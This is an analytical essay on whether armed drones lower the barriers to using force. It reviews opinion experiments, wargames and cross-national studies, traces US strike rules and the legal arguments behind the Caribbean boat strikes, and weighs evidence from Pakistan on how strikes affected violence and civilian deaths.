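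Good alternatives reduced support for an attack by 10 to 20 percentage points, whichever weapon people read about. If drones made people careless, those who read about a drone attack should have taken little notice of the alternatives. Walsh and Schulzke take the result as evidence that fears of a moral hazard among the American public are overstated.

The result counts against the strong claim that people stop looking for other solutions once no soldier is at risk. But the experiment did not test a choice between force and diplomacy. The alternatives in the story were dropping weapons to the Iraqis and flying in more Iraqi troops, which would change who does the fighting without ending it. The experiment could also have missed a modest difference, because fewer than 400 people read about each weapon.

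Voters also care somewhat about the harm to foreigners that worries Kaag and Kreps. Support fell when Walsh and Schulzke told respondents that an attack was likely to kill civilians. Outside an experiment, though, voters can react to civilian deaths only if they hear about them.

*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, based on a survey in March 2021, adds that people judge strikes by why a country uses drones and who restrains it, as well as by soldiers' safety. Respondents saw strikes under multilateral control as more legitimate, and they could absolve the country of blame for civilian deaths when such strikes supported battlefield operations. Outside oversight may therefore make voters more forgiving of civilian deaths as well as making those deaths rarer.

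### From voters to leaders

A leader determined to attack may ignore a shift of a few points in the polls. But a small effect on public opinion could have a larger effect on leaders, because they tend to overestimate how much the public minds casualties. Walsh and Schulzke cite research that found this mistake widespread among American policymakers. A president who overestimates the backlash from losing a pilot will also overestimate the political benefit of using a drone.

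There is some evidence that political pressure affects which forces leaders choose. Chavez and Gannon (2023) argue that politically vulnerable leaders interfere more in how the military fights and push it towards high-technology forces that carry less risk and give civilians more control over how operations look.

Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, studied George W. Bush and Barack Obama during the war in Afghanistan. They estimated each president's attitude to risk by scoring the verbs in his statements. They concluded in a later summary, *How Will Trump Wage War?* (Political Violence at a Glance), that Obama relied heavily on drones because he was averse to risk, while Bush was readier to send crewed aircraft. They put drone strikes at around 50 under Bush and more than 500 under Obama.

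Two presidents are too few to separate the effects of temperament and timing. Obama inherited a larger fleet of drones and a campaign that Bush had already accelerated in 2008. More importantly, Obama may have used many drones in place of jets, so his preference for them does not show that he was readier to use force. The studies of presidents and vulnerable leaders mainly explain how leaders fight, and offer much less evidence on whether they would have fought at all.

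Experiments with military personnel come closer to the decision to use force. In the doctoral dissertation *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked civilians and military respondents whether they would start an operation in an imagined crisis and had them explain their answers. Military participants also played wargames in which some teams had a drone available and others a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones lower the political barriers to starting operations, mainly because no one on the attacking side can die. *Wargame of Drones*, a later article from this line of research, describes this view as the "emerging consensus" among scholars.

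Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) adds case studies of American and Israeli operations and argues that drones make military confrontations more frequent but less likely to escalate. Wargames are better evidence about decision-makers than polls, because teams have to argue over a plan and deal with its results for a few hours. However, a wargame starts with a crisis someone else has written, so it can show that people prefer to send a drone once a crisis has begun, but not how many real crises a country with drones will start or enter. In a working paper written after 16 years of extensive drone use, CNAS called the effect on policymakers a "less-explored" question.

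### Do states with drones get into more conflicts?

The final step in the argument is about behaviour, and the most direct test would compare states that have armed drones with states that do not. Hung (2024) did this in a Duke University master's thesis, *The Small-State Drone Advantage*, using pairs of countries that included a small state, year by year from 2000 to 2020. Hung examined whether the two countries were in a crisis, which could begin with a threat or a troop movement as well as an attack. Hung expected drones to reduce crises by deterring enemies, but also considered that they might embolden their owners.

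Hung found no significant link between drones and crises in either direction. In the fuller of the two analyses, which accounts for wealth, military capability, type of government and alliances, drones were associated with a rise of 0.9 percentage points in the yearly chance of a crisis, from about 4 per cent without them. But the margin of error runs from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 5.4, so the result is compatible with drones preventing most of these crises or more than doubling them. Hung also suggests that deterrence in some places and boldness in others may cancel each other out.

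Another problem is that Hung counted a country as having drones only from the year it first used them in combat, because purchase dates are hard to find. Every state recorded as an owner had therefore already been fighting. A state that bought drones and deterred its neighbours from attacking would be recorded as having none.

Even with perfect purchase records, it would be hard to separate the effect of owning armed drones from the danger a state already faces, because states with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem are more likely to seek them (the selection problem). Suppose that drones have no effect on the risk of a crisis, and that of 100 states, 20 have a bitter dispute and a 10 per cent chance of a crisis each year, while the other 80 have a 1 per cent chance. If ten states from each group buy drones, the owners will average a 5.5 per cent chance of a crisis and the rest about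 2.1 per cent. An analyst who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that drones more than double the risk.

Selection can also hide a real effect. If exporters refuse to sell to states that seem about to go to war, the states that own drones will be unusually peaceful, and drones could make them more aggressive without raising their aggression above the average. Statistical controls adjust only for measured differences, and no dataset records a government's private expectation of war. China's entry into the export market may help researchers get around this problem, because it made armed drones available to many states at roughly the same time, whatever their plans. Researchers would still have to account for why some of those states chose to buy them and others did not.

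Crises are also rare. Twenty countries with a 4 per cent yearly risk of a crisis would have about eight crises between them in ten years. If owning drones raised that risk by a quarter, they would have about ten, and chance alone often produces a difference of two. Researchers can count more events if they study other outcomes, such as terrorism. The MIT Center for International Studies published a cross-national study of armed drones and terrorism, but the number of terrorist attacks in a country does not measure how readily its government uses force.

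A larger study of the same kind might still miss the effect that critics of drones fear most. Hung's data cover crises between states, but the cost argument applies best to small, optional attacks. Many of these are on armed groups in countries whose governments quietly consent, and the United States could strike such a group a hundred times without adding a crisis to the data. To find out whether drones led to more such attacks, researchers need to study the history of particular campaigns, including what each government did before it had drones.

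## Have drone campaigns changed when and where states use force?

The United States tried to kill terrorist leaders abroad before it had armed drones. In August 1998, after al Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, President Clinton ordered cruise missile attacks on camps in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan. Osama bin Laden survived. Over the next year, officials received several reports of where he was staying, and each time they decided against another attack. The 9/11 Commission later found that the officials doubted the intelligence and worried about killing bystanders. A cruise missile strike also required hours of notice, and bin Laden might have left by then.

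None of those missile attacks would have put a pilot in danger, but Clinton's officials had no way to keep watching one man until a weapon arrived. The armed Predator gave their successors that ability. If strikes then became more common, the lack of risk to pilots is only one possible reason, and the ability to keep a target in view is another.

### From one strike to hundreds

In November 2002 a CIA Predator drone in Yemen killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi and five men travelling with him. The United States blamed al-Harethi for the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole. Yemen's government had agreed to the strike, and the United States did not attack there again for seven years. In Pakistan the CIA began drone strikes in 2004 and had carried out only about ten by the end of 2007.

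The campaign in Pakistan grew after a change of policy in mid-2008. President Bush stopped asking Pakistan's leaders to agree to each strike, and the CIA began attacking groups of unidentified men whose behaviour resembled that of militants, a practice called signature strikes. Obama continued both policies, and strikes peaked at roughly 120 in 2010. The CIA had owned armed drones for seven years by 2008, though few at first, so having them was not enough to produce a large campaign.

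The counts below for Bush and Obama come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that tracked the strikes. Those for Somalia come from New America, a Washington think tank, and the figure for Yemen comes from the military. All these figures include some attacks by jets and missiles. They leave out Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, where the United States was fighting larger wars, and the bombing of Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024 and 2025, which relied mostly on crewed aircraft and missiles. The boat total comes from Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) and covers only attacks the military has disclosed.

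| President | Strikes | Main rule for approving them |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, 2001–2009 | 57 in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia | Secret; looser in Pakistan from 2008 |
| Obama, 2009–2017 | 563 in the same countries | From 2013, senior officials review proposed targets |
| Trump, 2017–2021 | 219 in Somalia; more than 120 in Yemen in 2017 alone | Commanders decide within a plan for each country |
| Biden, 2021–2025 | 51 in Somalia | The White House approves most planned strikes |
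| Trump, since 2025 | More than 100 in Somalia in 2025; 73 on boats by the end of November 2026 | Commanders decide again; a separate secret order covers boats |

In Somalia, American air strikes fell from an average of about 55 a year in Trump's first term to about 13 under Biden, then rose to more than 100 in 2025. American forces could fly Reaper drones there throughout. The threat also changed, since al-Shabaab, the country's main Islamist armed group, was on the offensive in 2025. But an eightfold rise without any new technology suggests that a president's choices can matter more than whether drones are available.

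### Rules that each president can rewrite

Obama's May 2013 guidance required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. It also required that capture be unfeasible and that the target pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. These conditions applied only outside "areas of active hostilities", so commanders in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria could follow looser rules. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2015 that Obama had also secretly waived the imminent-threat condition for Pakistan.

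A president could therefore loosen the rules just by reclassifying a place. In March 2017 Trump moved parts of Yemen and Somalia into the category with looser rules, and that October he dropped the requirement that targets pose an imminent threat and the high-level review of individual strikes. In 2022 Biden again required White House approval for strikes, except those defending partner troops, which made up most American strikes in Somalia. CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relaxed Biden's limits in February 2025, letting commanders again approve strikes themselves and attack a wider range of militants.

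The attacks on boats that the administration accuses of carrying drugs follow different rules. Only members of groups on a secret list of "designated terrorist organizations" are eligible targets, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), an oversight report to Congress. General Francis Donovan, who commands American forces in the region, testified that the choice of targets depends on what a boat is doing and whether the people aboard belong to such a group.

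The order reportedly requires only "reasonable certainty" that the adult men aboard are members or affiliates. *Killing Spree*, a critical report by Isacson and Walsh for the advocacy group WOLA, points out that this is lower than Obama's standard of near certainty. It also cites Senator Tim Kaine, who said that evidence of drugs on the boat is not among the three secret criteria for choosing a target.

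The US military stopped the boat strikes in late June 2026, partly to help after earthquakes in Venezuela and partly to review its procedures. It resumed them in August with revised guidance meant to identify boats better, according to Drug War Chronicle's *US Kills Two More in Caribbean Boat Strike*. It has disclosed roughly ten strikes since then, compared with 19 boats hit between April and June. Stricter guidance may explain the drop, but traffickers may also be sending fewer boats.

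### How "imminent" came to mean something else

The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments hold that a state may also act just before an attack. The traditional test for this comes from a dispute over an 1837 raid, in which British forces crossed into the United States and burned the Caroline, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

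A militant asleep in a village cannot meet that test. A US Justice Department paper from 2011, which leaked in 2013, offered a different one for senior al Qaeda leaders who were American citizens, based on what the leader was doing rather than when an attack would come. A leader counted as an imminent threat if he was continually planning attacks and nothing showed that he had stopped, even if the government had no clear evidence of a particular attack in the near future. Officials could also consider whether they would get another chance to stop him.

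There is a serious reason for the change. A terrorist cell does not mass troops at a border, and once a bomber has set out, a government may have no way to find him. But under the new reading, almost any senior member of a terrorist group qualifies on any day. Drones also weaken the argument that chances to strike are fleeting, because a government that can follow a man for weeks will often get another chance, perhaps with better evidence or fewer people around him.

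Corn (2017), a law professor, argues in *Drone warfare and the erosion of traditional limits on war powers* that drones put similar pressure on the distinction between armed conflict and policing, where killing is a last resort. He says governments have been encouraged to use drones where the law is unclear because the attacks are precise and carry little risk to the attacker. He limits the point to conflicts with armed groups, because a clash between two armies is easy to recognise as an armed conflict. He reasons from incentives and does not compare decisions made with and without drones.

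The Trump administration justifies the boat strikes by saying that the United States is in an armed conflict with the drug cartels. If that were so, US forces could attack cartel fighters at any time without having to show that a threat was imminent. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said that nobody on the targeted boats appeared to pose an imminent threat to anyone's life.

### Britain kills Reyaad Khan

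Britain faced the same legal question once, in 2015. Its parliament had voted the year before to allow air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq, but not in Syria. On 21 August a British Reaper drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff, and two other fighters near the Syrian city of Raqqa. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament more than two weeks later, and acknowledged that this was Britain's first such strike in modern times in a country where it was not at war.

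Cameron argued that the strike was self-defence because Khan was directing attacks on Britain and nobody could arrest him in Raqqa. The attorney general had advised that the strike would be lawful, and the defence secretary authorised it. Parliament's intelligence committee later agreed that Khan posed a very serious threat, but complained that it could not fully judge how ministers had weighed that threat because the government had refused to hand over key papers they had seen before deciding. In 2017 the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, published the British test for imminence. It resembles the American one and includes factors such as the probability of an attack, its likely scale and whether there would be another chance to prevent it.

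The legal argument would also have covered a strike by a jet, but a drone made the strike easier in practice. British Reapers had been flying surveillance over Syria since late 2014, while British jets flew their strike missions over Iraq. A pilot over Raqqa would also have risked capture by Islamic State, which had captured a Jordanian pilot there in December 2014 and burned him alive.

Britain soon accepted that danger. Crewed Tornado jets attacked within hours of Parliament approving strikes in Syria in December 2015. The United States was also hunting British members of Islamic State around Raqqa and killed one of them, Junaid Hussain, a few days after Khan. Even without the Reaper, an American strike might well have killed Khan. The drone's clearest effect was to let Cameron act before he had won a parliamentary vote.

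### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

American presidents face a similar constraint. Under the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" without approval must tell Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end their involvement within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The law does not define hostilities.

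The American intervention in Libya reached the 60-day limit in May 2011, and Obama's lawyers disagreed about whether it had to stop. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* recounts how Obama rejected the view of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and decided that the operation did not amount to hostilities. His administration argued that the mission was limited, with American forces supporting NATO; that few Americans were exposed to harm; that escalation was unlikely; and that the means were modest, mainly attacks on air defences and occasional Predator strikes.

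The administration mentioned drones in this argument but relied more on the absence of ground troops, which it cited as a reason that both exposure and the risk of escalation were low. In Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, the use of soldiers on the ground similarly affected public opinion more than the use of pilots in the air.

Many in Congress rejected the reasoning. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text stating that the Libya operations, including "precision strikes by unmanned aerial vehicles", were hostilities. John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned Obama that he would be breaking the law. But Congress never forced the operation to end. It continued until October, and a later president could cite the precedent.

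### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat carrying 11 people between Venezuela and Trinidad. Two men survived and clung to the wreckage until a second attack killed them. By 5 December 2026, when a strike in the Caribbean killed two people, the campaign against alleged drug boats had killed at least 248, according to *US military kills two in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner. Drug War Chronicle, which opposes the campaign, puts the toll at 251, including 23 people who survived the initial blasts but were never recovered. After each attack the military typically posts a video and says that intelligence confirmed the boat's role in trafficking, but it has not published the evidence.

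*Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the government's secret legal memo, records that Trump authorised force against designated criminal groups on 25 July 2025 and that Hegseth issued the boat-strike order on 5 August. The Office of Legal Counsel signed the memo on 5 September, three days after the first attack.

The White House reported that attack to Congress on 4 September, which set the 60-day limit at 3 November. As the date approached, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* quotes a senior official's explanation. The official said the law applies to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way", while the strikes were "conducted largely by unmanned aerial vehicles launched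 from naval vessels", too far from the boats for anyone aboard them to hurt an American.

That statement is the main public evidence of how many of the strikes drones carried out, but it does not give a number. The Pentagon keeps secret which aircraft it used. According to Isacson and Walsh, the *New York Times* concluded from the videos and conversations with military experts that both Reapers and AC-130J gunships, which carry a crew, had taken part. The newspaper also reported that Reapers were flying from bases in El Salvador and Puerto Rico, which is hard to reconcile with drones being launched from ships. Drones could have carried out most of the strikes or far fewer.

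The legal argument also works for a crewed gunship, because people in a small open boat have little chance of shooting one down. It depends on how weak the target is, so it would apply to any weapon the target cannot counter. Drones make the argument easier to defend because an engine failure over the sea would not leave a crew in the water.

The government's reading has some support. In 1975 the State Department told Congress that it understood hostilities to mean American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with the enemy. Under that definition, shooting at people who cannot shoot back might not count. Just Security counters by citing the House committee report that accompanied the law in 1973. According to the report, Congress chose "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict" and could cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. Nixon's bombing of Cambodia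 had helped the law pass, so Congress probably did not mean to exclude air strikes.

Past practice also counts against the administration. Presidents of both parties reported strikes as hostilities when hardly any Americans were in danger, including Clinton's cruise missile strikes in 1998 and Trump's own attacks on the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018. The administration also justifies the killing by saying that the country is in an armed conflict, yet it denies that there are hostilities in order to avoid a vote. If Congress meant hostilities to be the broader term, the two claims cannot both be true.

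The reasoning goes further than Obama's. His lawyers combined four conditions, including a limited mission under a UN resolution, while the official in 2025 relied on the safety of American personnel. The memo reportedly adds that the strikes are not prolonged in "scope, nature, or duration", a claim that was easier to defend after one attack than after fifteen months. Just Security had observed after the first strike that a single attack probably would not raise the 60-day question, because the troops involved would no longer be in hostilities when the 60 days ended. The law was written with long deployments in mind, so it is poorly suited to a drone campaign made up of many such attacks, each over within minutes.

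The Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2026) objects that the Constitution's framers gave presidents a limited power to defend the country, and did not exempt some kinds of killing from Congress's control just because few Americans would get hurt. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer whom Isacson and Walsh quote, called the theory "a wild claim of executive authority" because it would cover any attack with a long-range weapon on people unable to shoot back. The senior military lawyer at the regional command reportedly thought the strikes illegal before they began, but more senior officials overruled him.

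Congress has not stopped the campaign. Resolutions to end it failed in the Senate in October 2025 and in the House that December, almost entirely along party lines. The public cannot check the memo's full argument. In September 2026 Engelmayer found that the Pentagon had treated the memo as its "effective law and policy", according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), but he also held that presidential privilege might still protect all of it. In October he refused to withdraw an order for details of who had received it.

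Under the decision rule described earlier, asking Congress for permission is a political burden, because the president may lose the vote and must defend the operation in public even if he wins. The "hostilities" argument removes that burden whenever no American is in danger. The strikes had killed 65 people by 2 November 2025, the day before the limit, and about three quarters of all the deaths have occurred since then.

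### Which strikes would have happened anyway?

In the large wars, drones mostly did work that jets could have done. Predators and Reapers released only about 13 per cent of the weapons that US Air Force aircraft used over Syria and Afghanistan in 2015 and 2016, according to Holland Michel. Jets were already flying over both countries and released weapons on about half of their missions, so commanders could have sent a jet against many of the same targets if the drones had carried no missiles.

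American Predators and Reapers released at least 1,588 weapons before 2014 and about 6,200 in the following three years. Much of the increase came from the new war against Islamic State, in which crewed aircraft did most of the bombing.

The 13 per cent excludes targets that drones found or marked for other aircraft. The campaign in Syria would probably have changed little if the Reapers had carried no missiles, but without the Reapers the jets would have had fewer targets. According to Holland Michel, drones also appear to have guided secret strikes by crewed aircraft in Yemen and probably Somalia. In December 2011 an American Predator spotted a group of people near the Turkey-Iraq border, and analysts took them for possible Kurdish fighters. The Americans passed the information to Turkey, whose aircraft killed 34 civilians.

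Pakistan is the best case for the view that drones led to strikes that would not otherwise have happened. Its government tolerated drones over the tribal areas but would not have tolerated regular bombing by American jets, and the United States had found raids too risky. In early 2005 Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, cancelled a raid on a meeting of al Qaeda leaders that Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, was expected to attend. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the force had grown to several hundred people, and that Rumsfeld thought the plan risked too many American lives and could damage relations with Pakistan. In January 2006 a CIA drone fired missiles at a house where the agency expected to find al-Zawahiri. He was not there, and the missiles killed about 18 villagers.

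One pair of decisions is weak evidence, since the intelligence may have differed, but it matches the choice in the invented example of the camp. The United States tried a ground raid in Pakistan in September 2008. Pakistan protested loudly, and the Americans largely gave up such raids while drone strikes multiplied. Most of the roughly 400 strikes in Pakistan would probably not have happened without drones, partly because other kinds of attack would have endangered American troops. Pakistan's willingness to overlook an unmanned aircraft was at least as important.

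Yemen and Somalia are intermediate cases. The United States attacked militants in Somalia with gunships in 2007, a cruise missile in 2008 and commandos in helicopters in 2009, before its first reported drone strike there in 2011. In Yemen it resumed attacks in December 2009 with cruise missile strikes, one of which killed about 40 civilians. American leaders were willing to attack both countries without drones, but did so only a few times a year. The number of strikes in Yemen rose to several dozen in 2012, after drones had returned. Al Qaeda's local branch had also captured towns there in 2011, which gave Obama more reason to attack, so drones cannot explain the whole increase.

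Other countries' experience is mixed too. Reapers carried out roughly a quarter of Britain's attacks in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, while its jets were also flying there. Holland Michel cites research by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that armed drones had measurably changed the use of air power in only three of seven Middle Eastern countries. Some officials said their governments had bought the drones mainly for prestige.

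The obvious alternative to striking the boats was to arrest their crews. For decades the US Coast Guard has chased suspect boats, fired warning shots, disabled engines and detained crews. Two former officers quoted by Isacson and Walsh say it has stopped more than 1,000 vessels this way without deliberately killing anyone. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued after the first strike that seizures don't work, because cartels expect to lose about 2 per cent of their cargo, but that blowing up their boats would stop them.

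Earlier presidents could have bombed these boats from crewed aircraft at almost no risk but chose not to, so fear of losing pilots cannot explain their restraint. Drones' low price cannot explain the change either, because the campaign had cost about $821 million by June 2026 and involved a large naval force. The difference was that a president wanted to treat smugglers as enemy fighters, and drones helped his lawyers argue that he did not need Congress's approval.

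The arrests have continued alongside the strikes, and the military will not say how it chooses between them. One in five of the suspect boats the Coast Guard stopped over 13 months in 2024 and 2025 had no drugs aboard. Between April and June 2026, the Coast Guard made 25 seizures and detained 45 people, according to the Lead Inspector General, while the air strikes killed an estimated 56.

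## Do drone strikes on armed groups reduce violence, and at what cost to civilians?

Since most American strikes in Pakistan probably depended on drones, the case for using them there rests on whether the strikes prevented more harm than they caused. Nearly all the strikes hit the tribal areas along the Afghan border, a mountainous region of about three million people where the Pakistani state had little presence. Al Qaeda took refuge there after 2001. The region was also a base for the Pakistani Taliban, who were fighting to overthrow Pakistan's government, and the Haqqani network, which attacked American troops in Afghanistan. Researchers have studied this campaign more closely than any other, and their results seem to conflict.

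### What a strike can do to an armed group

A strike can kill people whom a group struggles to replace, such as bomb-makers, forgers and commanders with contacts abroad. The effect of these losses depends on the group. *Is Technology the Answer?* (Walsh, 2018) cites one study in which targeted killings substantially shortened the time that terrorist groups lasted. In another, they helped to break up small, new groups without religious aims, but larger and older groups had time to plan who would replace their leaders.

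Fear of drone strikes may disrupt armed groups more than the strikes themselves. Militants who think a drone is overhead stop using phones, travel less, close training camps and suspect one another of informing. In letters that American forces captured, Osama bin Laden told followers to stay indoors on clear days and to move to Kunar, an Afghan province where mountains and trees would hide them from aircraft.

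Strikes can also make new enemies, an effect known as blowback. If missiles kill bystanders, or a foreign power bombs the country at will, some people may join the militants or shelter them. Other kinds of force have had this effect. Walsh and Schulzke note that accidental killings by American forces in Iraq led to more militant violence where the government was weakest.

Killing leaders may also remove a restraint on their followers. Experienced leaders may have learned that massacres reduce public support for their group, while younger fighters often want more violence. Al Qaeda's leaders repeatedly told its branches to kill fewer Muslim civilians, and the Iraqi branch ignored orders to stop beheading people. If a drone kills a leader, or frightens him into silence, he can no longer restrain his followers. Hiding from drones may therefore make complex plots harder to organise but crude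 attacks on markets more likely.

### Quieter weeks in the tribal areas

The CIA stepped up its strikes in Pakistan after violence had risen there, so simply comparing years with many and few strikes would be misleading. Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, instead used weekly data on strikes and attacks in each of the seven tribal districts from January 2007 to September 2011. They adjusted for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected all of them in the same week. They assume that the week of a strike is close to random because it depends on cloud cover, which drones are free and when officials are available to approve it.

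The districts averaged 0.88 militant attacks a week, but 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike, nearly a quarter lower. Johnston and Sarbahi estimate that one more strike a week would cut deaths and injuries in a district from 2.77 to 1.73 a week. They warn that this probably overstates what drones could achieve, since even in 2010 a district had only about one strike every three weeks. They found that areas within 25 km of the district also became slightly safer, with no clear sign that militants had moved their attacks elsewhere within 150 km.

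Johnston and Sarbahi could not show that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike, and they call it tactical rather than strategic. Attacks did not clearly rebound over the next five weeks, which is some evidence that militants had not just postponed them. A bigger doubt is that militants who gather in one compound are easier to hit and may be carrying out fewer attacks that week with or without a strike.

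Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, found a larger effect over a longer period. They compared parts of the tribal areas where drones could fly with parts where they could not, and linked the drone programme to 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. The affected area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before the programme, so attacks fell by roughly half and casualties by at least half.

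The strikes did too little damage to explain the whole drop, and Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear. Mir (2018) adds in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* that the results depended on local partners and swift action. A government that buys the same aircraft but lacks those partners or cannot act as quickly may achieve much less.

### When the leader dies and when he escapes

*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2020) tests whether killing an armed group's leader makes the group less violent by comparing groups whose leader died in a drone strike with groups whose leader survived one. Whether a leader is still in the house when the missile arrives is largely luck, so the two sets of groups should otherwise be similar.

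Rigterink began with 443 strikes between 2004 and 2015. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that the target was a "leader" in 137 of them. Stanford University researchers, working from independent profiles of the groups, also listed the target as a leader in only 45 of those 137. Of those 45 strikes, 15 killed their target and 30 missed.

Rigterink found that groups whose leader died in a drone strike carried out 48 per cent more attacks in the second month afterwards than groups whose leader escaped, 70 per cent more in the third and 53 per cent more in the sixth. After a miss, groups averaged about seven attacks a month. The difference in the other months could easily be due to chance, and Rigterink found no effect after the seventh month.

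The result also depends on what counts as al Qaeda. Rigterink includes its branches in Iraq, Yemen, North Africa and elsewhere, which carried out about 1,800 of the 1,850 al Qaeda attacks in the data. If only the core organisation and its South Asian branch count, the effect disappears. Rigterink replies that leaders in Pakistan tried to control the branches, and that some branch leaders spent time there. Even so, much of the finding depends on assuming that a leader's death in Pakistan changed what fighters did in Iraq and Yemen, where they were fighting other wars.

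Rigterink thinks loss of control best explains the increase in attacks. After a leader's death, groups left more attacks unclaimed, fought among themselves more often and were more likely to splinter. Groups with strong central control reacted most. But claimed attacks and attacks on soldiers also increased, which looks more like revenge or a show of strength than a loss of control.

The three results from Pakistan are compatible. Rigterink compared strikes that killed a group's leader with strikes that missed him. Drones were hunting the group in both cases, so the comparison doesn't capture the effect of the fear that Mir and Moore consider important. Rigterink also counted attacks worldwide, while the other two studies looked mainly at the tribal areas and nearby places. A drone campaign could therefore reduce violence locally even if each leader's death made his group more violent for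 some months. In that case, most of the benefit would come from the threat of attack, and killing another commander may add little.

Some of the violence may have moved to Pakistan's cities. In *The drawbacks of drones*, Gartzke and Walsh (2022) found that strikes killing militants led to more attacks on civilians in urban areas, while strikes killing civilians had no discernible effect on terrorism. They argue that militants fled to cities, where the state was stronger, and turned to easier targets. Johnston and Sarbahi would have missed attacks in Karachi or Lahore, which are well over 150 km from the tribal areas.

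Strikes may also have united Pakistan's armed groups. Walsh argues that the Americans could not always tell which group a man belonged to, so strikes also endangered members of groups that were not targets. This gave those groups a reason to cooperate with the targeted ones.

### Do strikes create more militants than they kill?

Shah (2018), in *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, interviewed people from Pakistan's tribal areas and found no evidence that drones had a significant effect on militant recruitment. Dawn's *Why drone blowback in Pakistan is a myth*, an earlier summary of this research, reported that 79 per cent of interviewees endorsed drones and 64 per cent believed that strikes hit militants accurately. Most locals reportedly preferred drones to the Pakistani army's offensives, which did more damage to homes and killed more civilians.

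Butt (2019), in *Article Review 108*, praises Shah for recording these views but doubts that they are typical. The 167 interviewees were displaced people whom Shah could reach, not a random sample. In four other surveys of the tribal areas between 2010 and 2017, 59 to 76 per cent of respondents opposed drone strikes. National opinion was even more hostile. In a 2014 poll, 66 per cent of Pakistanis disapproved of the strikes and 3 per cent approved.

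Disapproval does not necessarily lead to violence. Johnston and Sarbahi had no data on recruitment, but they point out that an angry young man must also weigh the risk of dying in a drone strike if he joins an armed group. A few people do act on their anger. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square in New York in 2010, told the court that his reasons included drone strikes and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Shah thinks Shahzad would probably have become a terrorist anyway.

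Butt also objects that Shah counts blowback only if strikes create more militants than they remove. That is a sensible test of whether strikes reduce the threat to the United States, but it leaves out harm to local people. Taliban gunmen killed hundreds of tribal elders and their relatives, often after accusing them of spying for the CIA. Johnston and Sarbahi found slightly fewer attacks on elders in weeks with a strike. Both can be true because a drone campaign can lead militants to hunt for informers, even if they carry out fewer attacks in the weeks when strikes occur.

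Research outside Pakistan is thinner. *Droned Out?*, based on 63 interviews in Yemen, reports very negative views of American counterterrorism there.

### Eighteen countries with armed drones

*Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022) compares terrorism before and after countries obtained armed drones, covering every country that did so between 2001 and 2019. It adjusts for wealth, type of government, civil war, American aid and terrorism in neighbouring countries. A newspaper summary, *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?* (Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), reports about six fewer attacks and 31 fewer deaths a year, or reductions of 35 and 75 per cent.

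If six fewer attacks a year is a 35 per cent reduction, a typical country would have had about 17 without drones and had 11 with them. If 31 fewer deaths is a 75 per cent reduction, it would have had about 41 deaths and had ten instead. Deaths per attack would then fall from 2.4 to 0.9, which is a surprisingly large change.

Schwartz and Fuhrmann are more confident that drones reduce terrorism than they are about how much, because the size of the effect varies with their statistical model. Their data cover only 18 countries, so one year of unusually severe terrorism in a single country can shift the average, especially for deaths.

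The direction of the effect is also open to doubt. Governments may buy drones when terrorism is unusually bad, in which case it would tend to fall anyway. Only 11 of the 18 countries carried out any drone strikes in the period, so part of the decline may come from surveillance or from other security measures that governments introduced at the same time. The study also counts only terrorism inside the country that owns the drones, so if an American strike led to a bombing in Lahore, it would not count against American drones. Kaag and Kreps worry about this kind of harm to foreigners.

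### Why the civilian death tolls differ

In July 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence published the government's first overall count of deaths from its strikes outside the main war zones. It estimated that 473 strikes over seven years had killed 64 to 116 civilians and about 2,400 to 2,600 fighters. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's lowest estimate of civilian deaths for the same period was more than three times the government's highest.

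| Who counted | Strikes covered | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, 2009–2015 | 64–116 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | The same | 380–801 |
| New America | Pakistan, whole campaign | 255–315 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Pakistan, whole campaign | 424–969 |

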